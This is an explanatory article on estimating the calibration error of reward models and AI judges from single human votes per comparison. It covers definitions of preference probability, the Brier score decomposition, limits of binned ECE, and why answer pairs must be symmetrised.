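# Measuring calibration error against vote frequencies when true preference probabilities are unknown

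## Preference probabilities, votes and calibration

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. A weather service is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which it forecast a 70% chance of rain. The same standard applies to any yes-or-no forecast, including a model's forecast of which of two answers people will prefer. AI developers use such models to train and grade chatbots. Nobody observes the true probability of these events, only whether it rained or which answer the reader chose.

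*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the responses of many language models. A user asked who the South African president is. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update" and advised checking a recent source. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". The user preferred GPT-4's answer. Suppose a model had given this choice a probability of 0.7. That could seem too low, because the other answer is out of date, or about right, because some readers dislike hedging. The single recorded choice can't settle the question, since it is consistent with 0.5, 0.7 and 0.99. Calling the prediction wrong requires another number to compare it with.

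A *comparison*, x, is a prompt with two candidate answers, of which a judge picks one. A *vote*, Y, is one recorded choice on a comparison; it equals 1 if the judge preferred the first answer and 0 if the judge preferred the second. If GPT-4's answer is listed first, the vote above is 1. The *predicted probability*, f(x), is the model's stated probability that the first answer is preferred, here 0.7. The *preference probability*, p*(x), is the probability that a judge drawn from the target population prefers the first answer. The dataset provides Y and the model provides f(x), but p*(x) is unknown, and researchers do not all define it the same way.

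### Three readings of a preference probability

A preference probability most commonly means the share of a population that prefers an answer. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) train language models to act as judges and define p*(x) as the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a given answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) uses the same definition. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) aims for a collection of reward functions in which the share favouring an answer matches the fraction of annotators who favour it. Under this reading, a probability of 0.7 describes disagreement between people, and it is undefined until the population is specified. For the same two answers, the share could be 0.7 among South African voters and 0.5 among schoolchildren elsewhere.

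A preference probability can also describe one person's judgments. The psychologist Thurstone's 1927 paper, *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, builds on the observation that people judge the same pair differently on different occasions. His basic case is a single observer who compares each pair often enough to yield a proportion. His second case extends the law to a group whose members each judge a pair once, which he regarded as an extra assumption. He thought it safe for handwriting samples unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Disputed chatbot answers may well split people in that way.

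People don't always make the same choice when they compare the same chatbot answers twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between two responses to their own past queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again with their earlier choices hidden. They took the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If every judge had the same fixed chance of picking the favoured side, independently in each session, 68% agreement would put that chance at 0.8, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and the scale also had an "about the same" option, so a judge who moved to a tie would count as inconsistent.

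The population share is the average of the individual chances. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives each annotator i their own probability p_i and defines the population value as the mean of p_i over randomly drawn annotators. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) averages over a fixed panel of annotators in the same way. A preference probability of 0.7 can arise because seven people in ten always choose the first answer and three never do, or because everyone chooses it with probability 0.7. The two populations look the same if each judge votes once. If each judge voted twice on the same pair, those in the first population would always repeat their vote, while those in the second would repeat it about 58% of the time. The definition above covers both cases, because p*(x) is just the chance that a randomly drawn judge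 votes for the first answer.

In the remaining reading, p*(x) is a parameter of an assumed model of choice, usually the one built into reward models.

### How a reward model yields a probability

A reward model gives a single number, a reward, to a prompt and one answer. Developers usually make one by taking a trained language model and replacing its output layer with one that returns a score. Write the comparison x as a prompt q with answers a and b. The Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, turns the two rewards into a probability:

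f(x) = sigmoid(r(q, a) − r(q, b)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Many papers write the same gap as r(x, y) − r(x, y′), where x is the prompt alone. If the first answer has a reward of 2.15 and the second a reward of 1.30, the gap is 0.85 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.427), or about 0.70. Swapping the answers changes the sign of the gap and gives 0.30. Training adjusts the rewards to raise the probability the formula gives to the choices people recorded.

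The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 102.15 and 101.30 would also give 0.70, so a single reward has no probabilistic meaning, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. The S-shaped curve is a choice too. It follows from assuming that a judge perceives each answer's reward plus random Gumbel noise and picks the answer with the higher total. Thurstone's law uses a normal curve instead, and other noise would give other curves.

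Taken literally, this formula also defines a preference probability. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for attaching uncertainty to reward models, adopts the usual assumption that a vote is a biased coin flip whose bias is the sigmoid of the gap between two true rewards. This definition no longer refers to different people or occasions. Liu and colleagues note that the formula implicitly assumes all annotators share the same preference mechanism, whereas real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values.

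Suppose judges differ in how they reward three answers, A, B and C. Half of them give A a reward 2 higher than B's and B a reward 2 higher than C's, while the other half are indifferent among all three. Averaged over all judges, A beats B 69% of the time, and B beats C 69% of the time. A single Bradley–Terry model that reproduces both figures must predict that A beats C 83% of the time, but the actual share is 74%. No single set of rewards can therefore reproduce all three population shares. In such a case, as Procaccia and colleagues explain, standard training fits the Bradley–Terry model that comes closest to the data.

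The population reading is therefore safer for measuring calibration. A reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula to compute f(x), and we can test f(x) against people's votes whether or not the formula describes people correctly. The test also works for models that don't use the formula, such as the AI judges of Li and colleagues, which write a probability as part of their answer.

### Why the probabilities matter as well as the rankings

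Reward models have two main uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a chatbot to produce answers with high rewards. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes several answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Best-of-N needs only a correct ranking, so doubling every reward would leave every pick unchanged, even though it would raise the gap of 0.85 to 1.70 and the probability of 0.70 to 0.85.

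Other uses depend on that number. A developer may send a query to a more expensive model, or withhold an answer for safety, when a probability crosses a threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* lists both as applications that need calibrated values. Some methods use the reward gap to measure uncertainty when choosing which comparisons to pay annotators to label. Li and colleagues add that a judge model should distinguish a 50/50 split from an 80/20 preference, which it cannot do if it gives only a verdict. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for systems meant to serve people with differing values, where developers want to know which preferences are widely shared and which are disputed.

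### Calibration and its error

The *calibration curve*, c(s), is the mean vote over all comparisons to which the model assigns probability s. It equals the mean of p*(x) over the same comparisons, because a vote is on average equal to its preference probability. A model is calibrated if c(s) = s for every s that it assigns. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, write this condition as E[Y | f(X)] = f(X), where E is the average over the whole population and X is a comparison drawn from it.

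The *true calibration error* is the average distance from this ideal, and it comes in two forms:

absolute: E |c(f(X)) − f(X)|

squared: E [(c(f(X)) − f(X))²]

Suppose a model predicts a 0.9 probability that judges prefer the first answer on 40% of comparisons, and judges prefer it in 80% of those. On the other 60%, the model predicts 0.6, and judges prefer the first answer 60% of the time. The absolute error is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and the squared error is 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. Readers comparing results across papers therefore have to check which form each paper uses. Without a qualifier, "true calibration error" here means the absolute form.

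A calibrated model can be wrong about every comparison. Suppose a model predicts 0.7 for two equally common kinds of comparison, one with a true preference probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.5. The mean of these probabilities is 0.7, so the calibration error is zero, although every prediction is off by 0.2. The *pointwise error*, the average squared distance between f(x) and p*(x), is 0.04. A model with zero pointwise error is always calibrated, but the converse is false. The wording of papers can blur this difference. For example, *RewardUQ* introduces calibration as a match between predictions and the true preference probabilities, but its formula requires a match only on average, among comparisons with the same prediction.

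Accuracy is separate from calibration. For a preference model, it is usually the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the answer with the higher predicted probability. If the testers put the two answers in random order, a model that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but cannot choose between them. If 90% of judges agree on each comparison and the model always gives their preferred answer a probability of 0.6, its accuracy is as high as possible, but its calibration error is 0.3.

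In experiments, higher agreement with the majority vote did not always come with lower calibration error. Li and colleagues tested versions of the language model Gemma-2-9B as a judge on 1,000 comparisons with ten votes each. Another language model simulated the voters by playing randomly drawn personas. Temperature scaling, which divides the judge's internal scores by one fitted constant, cannot change which answer the judge prefers, so agreement with the majority stayed at 80.7%, while the estimated calibration error fell from 0.129 to 0.083. A version trained by reinforcement learning agreed with the majority more often (87.1%) and came closer to the vote shares on individual comparisons, but its estimated calibration error was 0.088, slightly higher than the temperature-scaled version's.

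Thies and colleagues compared calibration with accuracy across many reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a model has to find the best of four answers. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest that a small slip in such tasks can ruin an answer, which makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to correctness.

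The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the vote, so lower is better. A prediction of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the vote is 1 and 0.49 if it is 0. If the preference probability is 0.7, predicting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, and any other prediction does worse on average; predicting 0.8 gives 0.22. This property makes the score useful for training, and the reinforcement learning just described used one minus the squared difference as its reward. The Brier score depends on how divided the judges are as well as on calibration, though some papers list it as a calibration measure. A perfect prediction has an expected score of 0.21 where the judges split 70/30 and about 0.05 where they split 95/5.

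Researchers use the name "expected calibration error", or ECE, for two different quantities. Chatterjee and Barber reserve it for the population quantity, mostly in its squared form, and call the binned version "binECE". Thies and colleagues define ECE on a finite test set, where they sort comparisons into bins by predicted probability and compare the average prediction with the observed frequency in each bin. *RewardUQ* defines the population quantity and then approximates it with bins under the same name. Because the two quantities can differ considerably, "true calibration error" here means the population quantity, and "ECE" or "binned estimate" means the number computed from votes.

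## What one vote per comparison can and cannot show

A tester can measure calibration from votes without knowing the true preference probabilities, because calibration is a condition on group averages, and the average vote in a large group of comparisons is close to the group's average preference probability. However, one vote per comparison is not enough to check whether a single prediction matches the true probability p*(x). This limit affects most tests of preference models because, as Li and colleagues note, most existing datasets have too few votes per comparison to estimate each probability reliably.

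### From single votes to a group average

A single vote can rule out only a preference probability of exactly 0 (if the vote is 1) or exactly 1 (if the vote is 0). A vote of 1 slightly favours high values, since it is 1.8 times as likely under a preference probability of 0.9 as under 0.5, but the standard 95% confidence interval from that one vote runs from 0.025 to 1. In *Calibration*, van Fraassen (1983) makes the same point about a forecaster who announces a 0.8 chance of rain, writing that the weather that day "does not make his forecast correct or incorrect".

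Averages are more informative, because the calibration curve is the mean preference probability as well as the mean vote at each prediction s:

E[Y | f(X) = s] = E[p*(X) | f(X) = s] = c(s).

The model in the earlier example predicts 0.7 for an equal mix of comparisons whose true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5. In a random sample of 1,000 comparisons with one vote each, the first kind should contribute about 450 votes for the first answer and the second kind about 250, for a total of about 700. The standard deviation of this total is about 14, so the vote frequency will usually fall between 0.67 and 0.73. The tester can calculate this frequency without knowing which comparisons are of which kind or estimating any of the 1,000 probabilities.

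Vote frequencies estimate the same c(s) that a tester would get by averaging the true probabilities p*(x) within each group. Knowing every p*(x) would only make the estimate more precise. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the estimate of c(0.7) would fall from about 0.014 to 0.006. The appendix to *RewardUQ* therefore understates the method's value when it presents measuring deviation from vote frequencies as a practical necessity, used because the true probabilities are unknown. However, the result depends on who votes, because the votes estimate the average for whatever population the judges come from.

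### What calibration leaves out

In a second population, every comparison with a prediction of 0.7 has a preference probability of 0.7. A randomly drawn comparison gets a vote of 1 with probability 0.7, as in the population that mixes 0.9 and 0.5, so lists of predictions and votes from the two populations have the same distribution. No statistic computed from such a list, however long, can be used to determine whether the model's predictions are all exactly right or all off by 0.2.

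A short derivation shows where the missing error goes. Split the gap between prediction and preference probability at the calibration curve:

f − p* = (f − c(f)) + (c(f) − p*).

Then square both sides and average. Among comparisons with equal f, the first bracket is constant and the second averages to zero, so their product drops out. This leaves

E[(f − p*)²] = E[(f − c(f))²] + E[Var(p* | f)].

Pointwise error equals squared calibration error plus the average variance of p* among comparisons given the same prediction. For the mixed population, the sum is 0 + 0.04 = 0.04. If the model had predicted 0.8 for both kinds of comparison, the sum would be 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, which matches the average of the two squared errors, 0.1² and 0.3².

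Squared calibration error is therefore a lower bound on pointwise error. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) likewise treats calibration as a "sanity check" that a bad forecaster can pass. Recalibration by temperature scaling changes the probability assigned to each group but keeps the same comparisons together, so it can reduce the first term of the formula but not the second.

A model needs very little information to be calibrated. Van Fraassen proves this in his "calibration lemma." His forecaster sorts days into classes and announces, for each day, the actual frequency of rain in its class. The days with a forecast of r all belong to classes in which it rains with frequency r, so it rains with frequency r across those days. The classes can be as coarse as the forecaster likes. If people choose the longer answer in 60% of comparisons, a model that measures only length and gives the longer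 answer a probability of 0.6 has no calibration error.

A model that always predicts 0.5 is the extreme case. A symmetrised test set contains every comparison in both orders, so exactly half of its votes go to the first answer, whatever the judges chose. The model's binned estimate is therefore zero on any such test set. But if 90% of judges agree on each comparison, every prediction is off by 0.4 and the model's pointwise error is 0.4² = 0.16.

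Dawid gives a weather example in which it rains every second day. One forecaster always announces 50%, while a second announces 0% or 100% and is always right. Both are perfectly calibrated. Dawid separates them by checking only the odd days, when the first forecaster still announces 50% but it always rains.

The same method works for preference models. If the comparisons with a true probability of 0.9 are factual questions and those at 0.5 are matters of taste, calculating vote frequencies separately for the two kinds will reveal both errors of 0.2. Splitting the comparisons this way turns some of the hidden variance into visible calibration error, and one vote per comparison is enough as long as each subgroup is large. But variance within the subgroups stays hidden, and repeated splitting eventually leaves subgroups of one comparison and one vote, which are too small to estimate a frequency.

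When unlike cases are pooled, good overall calibration may not show that each forecast is good. Van Fraassen imagines someone who gives rain a probability of 1/6 and then gives the same probability to a one on each of a thousand rolls of a fair die. Calibration over all 1,001 forecasts will probably be good, but that is no evidence about the rain forecast. Similarly, a model can have good overall calibration on a test set made up mostly of one kind of comparison, but this is little evidence about its predictions for other kinds.

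### What the Brier score adds

The Brier score compares each prediction with its own vote, so it responds to errors that cancel within a group. For a given comparison, the vote differs from p* by an amount with mean zero and variance p*(1 − p*). Expanding the square therefore gives

E[(f − Y)²] = E[(f − p*)²] + E[p*(1 − p*)].

The expected Brier score is pointwise error plus a term for how divided the judges are. That term depends on the comparisons and the judges but not on the model. It cancels when two models are scored on the same votes, so the difference between their scores estimates the difference between their pointwise errors.

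In the population that mixes 0.9 and 0.5, the disagreement term is 0.17. A model that predicts 0.7 for every comparison has an expected score of 0.21, and a model that correctly predicts 0.9 or 0.5 for each comparison has an expected score of 0.17. Both have zero calibration error. With 1,000 votes, the standard error of the difference in scores is about 0.005, so even a test this small will almost certainly rank the better model first.

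A Brier score does not show how far even the better model is from p*. In each of these populations, a model predicts 0.7 for every comparison:

| Preference probabilities | Pointwise error | Disagreement term | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 70% equal to 1, 30% equal to 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

The score is calibration error plus the average of c(f)(1 − c(f)). This average equals the variance of p* within groups plus the disagreement among judges on the same comparison. With one vote per comparison, we can estimate the average but not separate its two parts. We can separate them with repeated votes on the same comparison.

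The same identity explains why developers can train a model on single votes. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible judge model maximizes the expected value of their Brier-based reward by stating p*(x) on almost every comparison. They trained their models on 50,000 comparisons with one simulated vote each. The proof describes the best possible model and does not estimate how far a trained one falls short of it.

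The identity holds only when predictions are scored against individual votes, and published Brier scores do not always seem to be computed that way. Li and colleagues report both a Brier score and the mean squared distance from the ten-vote share. If they had scored predictions against individual votes, the two figures would differ by almost the same amount for every model on the same test set. The difference ranges from 0.018 to 0.039 across the versions of Gemma-2-9B, so they probably scored against the majority choice. Such a score favours predictions near 0 or 1 and does not rank models by closeness to p*.

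### Predictions that rarely repeat

The derivations above group comparisons with exactly the same prediction. A reward model seldom gives two comparisons the same probability, so a group may hold only one vote. To estimate c(0.7), a tester has to also use votes from comparisons with nearby predictions, such as 0.69 and 0.71. This assumes that the calibration curve changes little over that range, which the tester cannot confirm from the votes alone.

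Suppose predictions are spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.51. In one scenario, every preference probability is 0.5 and every vote is a coin flip, so the squared calibration error is below 0.0001. In another, the range is divided into a billion slivers, and a separate coin flip for each sliver, made before any voting, decides which side all judges favour. The calibration curve then jumps between 0 and 1, and the squared calibration error is about 0.25.

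If the tester collects one vote on each of 1,000 comparisons, the chance that any two comparisons fall in the same sliver is only about 1 in 2,000. If none do, the votes are independent coin flips in both worlds, and the tester cannot tell which world produced them. A larger test set would not help, because the slivers could be even thinner.

Chatterjee and Barber, adapting an earlier result by Angelopoulos and colleagues, state the theorem that follows from such cases. Suppose a model's possible predictions include a whole interval around some number c between 0 and 1. Let Ê be any estimator of the squared calibration error that uses n comparisons with one vote each. Then

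sup |E[Ê] − squared calibration error| ≥ c(1 − c)/2,

where sup is the largest value over all possible populations of comparisons and votes. The sample size does not appear on the right-hand side. For c = 0.5 the bound is 0.125, half the largest squared error in the example.

The factor of one half arises because an estimator has nearly the same expected value in both worlds, so that value must differ from one of the true values by at least half the distance between them. When predictions are close to c and a share c of the slivers favours the first answer, the true values are about 0 and c(1 − c). For absolute calibration error, the distance is 2c(1 − c), so the same argument gives a bound of c(1 − c), or 0.25 at c = 0.5.

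This worst-case result rules out an estimator with a guarantee for every population, but an estimator can still work well in the populations that testers meet in practice. Chatterjee and Barber prove that their estimator approaches the truth in any one fixed population as votes accumulate. The worst-case result implies that no single sample size is large enough for all populations.

To get a guarantee at a given sample size, they limit the total variation of c(s) − s, which is the sum of all its rises and falls as s goes from 0 to 1. In the second world that sum is around half a billion. They consider the limit mild because the functions that standard classifiers learn are usually smooth or monotone. It seems reasonable for reward models too, since people's choice between two answers would not plausibly reverse each time the predicted probability rose by a fifty-billionth, the width of a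 sliver here. But the support for this assumption comes from knowledge of models and people, and the votes cannot provide it.

When a model has only a few possible outputs, vote frequencies can estimate its calibration curve without any assumption about the curve's shape, given enough comparisons at each output. For example, a judge model that writes its probability to two decimal places can give only 101 different values.

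### Do single cases have true probabilities?

Pointwise error makes sense only if each comparison has its own preference probability. Statisticians and philosophers have long disagreed about whether a one-off event, such as rain tomorrow, has its own probability.

Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) argues that weather forecasting doesn't need a "true" probability of rain on a given day, because calibration compares forecasts with what happened. H. V. Roberts had suggested defining that probability as the frequency of rain on days identical in all relevant respects. Dawid doubted that selecting such days was practically meaningful, or that different forecasters would agree on the selection. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid rejects objective individual risks more bluntly, writing that "there are no such things!"

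This difficulty is known as the reference class problem. Dawid gives the example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the rate at which he fails other exams or the rate at which other students fail this one. Both choices are defensible, but they usually give different numbers. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) raises the problem for algorithmic risk scores and criticises arguments that infer how confident one should be in an individual case from a fact about groups, such as calibration.

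Preference probabilities are easier to define for a single case than the chance of rain. On the population reading, p*(x) is the share of a real group of people who prefer the first answer, which Dawid would call an enumerative probability. It exists for a single comparison even if each person's choice is completely predictable, because the share is taken over judges rather than similar comparisons. A researcher with enough money could poll them all. Pointwise error is therefore a definite quantity on this reading, although single votes do not reveal it.

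The reference class problem arises again in predicting how one particular judge will vote. For a nurse from Durban, the relevant vote share might be that among South Africans, among nurses or among people who voted as she did before. Dawid answers that a probability is relative to the information behind it. A forecaster with more detailed information will give different probabilities to the cases that a well-founded forecast puts at 0.4, but those probabilities will average 0.4. Even if full information would make every outcome certain, 0.4 can be the right forecast for someone without it. Likewise, p*(x) is relative to the text of the comparison and averages over everything that distinguishes one judge from another.

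Dawid also proves that two forecasters who use the same information must agree in the long run if both are calibrated on every subset of cases that this information can pick out. The result does not fix the probability of any single case, because changing the forecasts for a finite number of cases would not affect long-run calibration. There is also no general method for producing such forecasts. Oakes (1985) gives a counterexample in which each day's chance of rain depends on the forecast but never equals it. Among days with the same forecast, the frequency of rain then settles on a number different from the forecast. A model's calibration therefore cannot be guaranteed in advance and has to be tested.

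### Is frequency the right standard?

Van Fraassen defends frequency as the standard for probability judgments. In his view, these judgments are meant to indicate reliably how often things happen, and calibration is to them what truth is to ordinary statements. He supports this with a theorem that a person's probabilities obey the rules of probability if and only if they could still come arbitrarily close to perfect calibration on a suitable extension of the cases judged. Assigning a probability of 1/6 to both "rain" and "no rain", for example, makes such calibration impossible.

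*The calibration question* (1984) holds that long-run frequency is irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any particular event. It proposes treating calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) make a related distinction between being rational and being calibrated. A forecaster who learns no outcomes while forecasting and sees the events as interchangeable should expect to be calibrated only if he or she also considers them independent.

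Their condition can easily fail for preferences. Suppose a forecaster is unsure whether a population likes cautious answers, and thinks it equally likely that 90% or 50% of votes will go to them. For any single comparison, 0.7 is a sensible forecast. But the forecaster knows beforehand that over a thousand comparisons, the vote frequency will be near 0.9 or 0.5, not 0.7. So a poor calibration result can come from reasonable uncertainty about something that all the comparisons share.

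Feedback changes the result. Dawid's 1982 theorem concerns a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the rules of probability, who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. Such a forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, even on subsets of days chosen using information available the evening before. Dawid found this troubling because real forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet one who corrects future forecasts because of a bad record is being incoherent. He concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as people treat a statistical system, which they modify or discard when it conflicts with reality. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, did not find this certainty unreasonable. He asked which finite run of outcomes should persuade anyone of miscalibration, since no finite run determines a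 long-run limit.

These objections concern what a person may rationally believe, and they are weaker for a tool that makes thousands of predictions. A developer who sends uncertain comparisons to human reviewers will be worse off if the model is miscalibrated, whatever the cause. Dawid's advice fits this case well, because nobody has to regard a reward model as coherent. The objection in *The calibration question* still applies when someone uses a calibrated 0.7 as evidence about a single comparison.

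Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, propose a standard that does not require knowing the true probabilities. Each case is given an artificial outcome that equals 1 with the predicted probability. The predictions meet the standard if no test in a chosen family can tell real outcomes from artificial ones, meaning that each test's probability of returning "yes" differs between the two by at most a small number ε. For preference data, a test would receive a comparison and either the real vote or an artificial one.

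True calibration error is the largest difference between real and artificial votes that a test can detect using only the predicted probability and the vote. The best such test answers "yes" to a vote of 1 where c(f) is above f, and to a vote of 0 where c(f) is below f. Its chance of answering "yes" differs between real and artificial votes by E |c(f) − f|, which is the true calibration error. A test that also used the comparison itself, and knew whether p* was above or below f for each one, would reach E |p* − f|. In the population that mixes 0.9 and 0.5, E |c(f) − f| is 0 and E |p* − f| is 0.2. A test can reach 0.2 there if it can recognise the two kinds of comparison.

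Dwork and colleagues describe a more extreme case in which half of all individuals are certain to have the outcome and half are certain not to, but no efficient procedure can tell which are which. A prediction of 1/2 for everyone is wrong by 1/2 in each case, yet no feasible observation can refute it. They regard it as the best prediction that limited computing power allows. If the two halves were easy to tell apart, observed outcomes would refute it.

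Multicalibration lies between these extremes. It requires a model to be calibrated within each of a chosen collection of subgroups as well as overall. Dwork and colleagues prove that this is essentially equivalent to passing tests that use each case, its prediction and its outcome. They also show that a model of moderate size can pass these tests, however complicated the real process is. Stronger tests may also use the model's code or its predictions on new cases. Under plausible assumptions from complexity theory, passing some families of these stronger tests requires a model far larger than the tests themselves.

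## Computing the binned estimate from preference data

Most published tests of preference models are simpler than these. They use only the predicted probability and the vote, and they pool comparisons with nearby predictions into bins. For a test on 1,000 comparisons with one vote each, the steps are:

1. Hold out the comparisons. Nobody should have used them to train the model, choose its settings or fit a temperature. This split has to come before step 3. Otherwise a comparison could land in the training data and its swapped copy in the test set.
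2. Compute the predicted probability f(x) for each comparison.
3. Symmetrise the test set by adding each comparison again with the answers swapped. The copy has the prediction 1 − f(x) and the vote 1 − Y, so 1,000 comparisons become 2,000 rows.
4. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into B bins, and put each row into the bin that contains its prediction.
5. Average the predictions and the votes in each bin. The average vote is the vote frequency.
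6. Take the absolute gap between the two averages, multiply it by the bin's share of all rows, and add up the results.

As a formula,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |V_b − F_b|,

where the sum runs over the bins, n_b is the number of rows in bin b, N is the total number of rows, V_b is the vote frequency and F_b is the average prediction.

Suppose that on 600 of the comparisons, the model gives its favoured answer a probability between 0.5 and 0.75, with an average of 0.62, and the judge picks that answer 348 times. On the other 400, the probability is above 0.75, with an average of 0.88, and the judge picks the favoured answer 312 times. Four bins of equal width then give this table:

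| Bin | Rows | Average prediction | Votes for first answer | Vote frequency | Gap | Share of rows × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 400 | 0.12 | 88 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 600 | 0.38 | 252 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 600 | 0.62 | 348 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 400 | 0.88 | 312 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.064. Squaring the gaps before weighting them gives the squared version, about 0.005. Either estimate can be above or below the true calibration error, and both depend on the choice of bins.

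Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced the name and formula for expected calibration error in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015). They compared the share of positive outcomes with the average predicted probability in each of ten bins. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues applied the idea to classifiers with many classes in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), comparing how often the model's top choice was right with the probability the model assigned to it.

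### Why the answers have to be swapped

Developers usually store a preference as a chosen answer and a rejected one. If a tester lists the chosen answer first and skips step 3, every vote is 1, and so is the vote frequency in every bin. The weighted gaps then add up to 1 minus the average prediction, regardless of how the bins are chosen. In the example, the sum would be about 0.40 instead of 0.064, assuming that within each confidence range the model is equally confident when right and when wrong.

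The unswapped number also makes overconfident models look better. Suppose that in every comparison, 70% of judges prefer one answer. A model that gives the popular answer a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated. It gives the chosen answer an average probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so its unswapped "error" is 0.42. A model that gives the popular answer a probability of 0.99 has a true calibration error of 0.29, but its unswapped "error" is only about 0.30, so it looks better than the calibrated model.

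*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) describes a related mistake. The tester bins comparisons by the model's probability for the chosen answer, but compares that probability with the model's accuracy instead of the vote. A prediction above 0.5 for the chosen answer is correct by definition, so accuracy is 1 in every bin above 0.5 and 0 in every bin below. If no bin straddles 0.5, the resulting error equals 1 minus the average probability of the model's favoured answer, regardless of the judges' choices. This error is 0.276 in the example, and can reach zero only if every prediction is 0 or 1.

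Data are still commonly stored this way. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) always places the preferred item second in each pair, so the label is always 1, and gives this as the reason its calibration diagrams cover only half of the probability range. Such a diagram is sound if it plots accuracy against the probability of the answer the model favours, but not if it plots the frequency of the label, which is always 1.

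Randomizing the order of each pair would also fix the problem, but the result would then depend partly on which orders were drawn. Including each pair in both orders avoids this randomness. Shen and colleagues recommend this approach, and *RewardUQ* follows them.

Swapping is necessary because "the first answer" has no fixed meaning from one comparison to the next. It isn't needed for a rain forecast, or for an example from Thies and colleagues in which a model predicts whether people rank rock above pop. In that example, the event is the same for every person, and a model could consistently overestimate the popularity of rock.

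### The same number from confidence and accuracy

A model's *confidence* is the larger of the probabilities it gives the two answers, so it lies between 0.5 and 1. A tester can skip the copies, sort the original 1,000 comparisons into bins by confidence, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. In the example, this gives 0.6 × |0.58 − 0.62| + 0.4 × |0.78 − 0.88| = 0.064, the same as before.

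The two methods agree because each comparison contributes one row to the upper half of the symmetrised set. That row lists the model's favoured answer first, so its prediction is the model's confidence, and its vote is 1 exactly when the vote went to that answer. The other row falls in the mirror-image bin, where the average prediction is 1 − F_b and the vote frequency is 1 − V_b, so the gap is the same size. Each gap therefore appears twice, each time with half the weight.

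*RewardUQ* calls it essential to include both orders of each pair when binning. This is true when comparing predictions with vote frequencies, but not when comparing confidence with accuracy. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) lists the common criticism that the confidence version ignores every probability except the highest. With only two answers, this loses no information because the other probability is 1 minus the confidence.

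The match requires bins that mirror each other around 0.5. With five equal-width bins, the middle one runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and contains both copies of every comparison that falls in it. Its average prediction and vote frequency are then both exactly 0.5, so it shows no gap, no matter how wrong the model is on those comparisons. An even number of equal-width bins avoids this.

A prediction exactly on a bin limit and its mirrored copy can also fall in bins that don't mirror each other. Guo and colleagues define bins that include their upper limit but not their lower one. With four equal-width bins, a prediction of exactly 0.75 belongs to the third bin and its copy at 0.25 to the first, although the third bin's mirror image is the second. Reward models seldom produce a value exactly on a limit, but an AI judge that writes round numbers such as "0.75" may do so often.

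A reward model scores each answer separately, so swapping the answers always turns f into 1 − f. An AI judge that reads both answers in one prompt may favour whichever comes first, so its predictions for the two orders may not add up to 1. The tester has to run such a judge in both orders, and the confidence shortcut no longer gives the same number.

### Reading a reliability diagram

A *reliability diagram* plots each bin's vote frequency against its average prediction. The table above gives the points (0.12, 0.22), (0.38, 0.42), (0.62, 0.58) and (0.88, 0.78). A perfectly calibrated model's points would lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. These points form a line flatter than the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. For example, answers that the model gives an average probability of 0.88 receive only 78% of the votes. An underconfident model produces an S-shaped curve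 that lies below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right.

Each point's vertical distance from the diagonal is the gap in the table, and the ECE is the average of these distances weighted by rows. As Guo and colleagues point out, the usual diagram doesn't show how many cases each bin holds, so a large gap may come from very few comparisons. The diagrams in *RewardUQ* shade each bar according to the size of its bin. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap (0.10 in the example).

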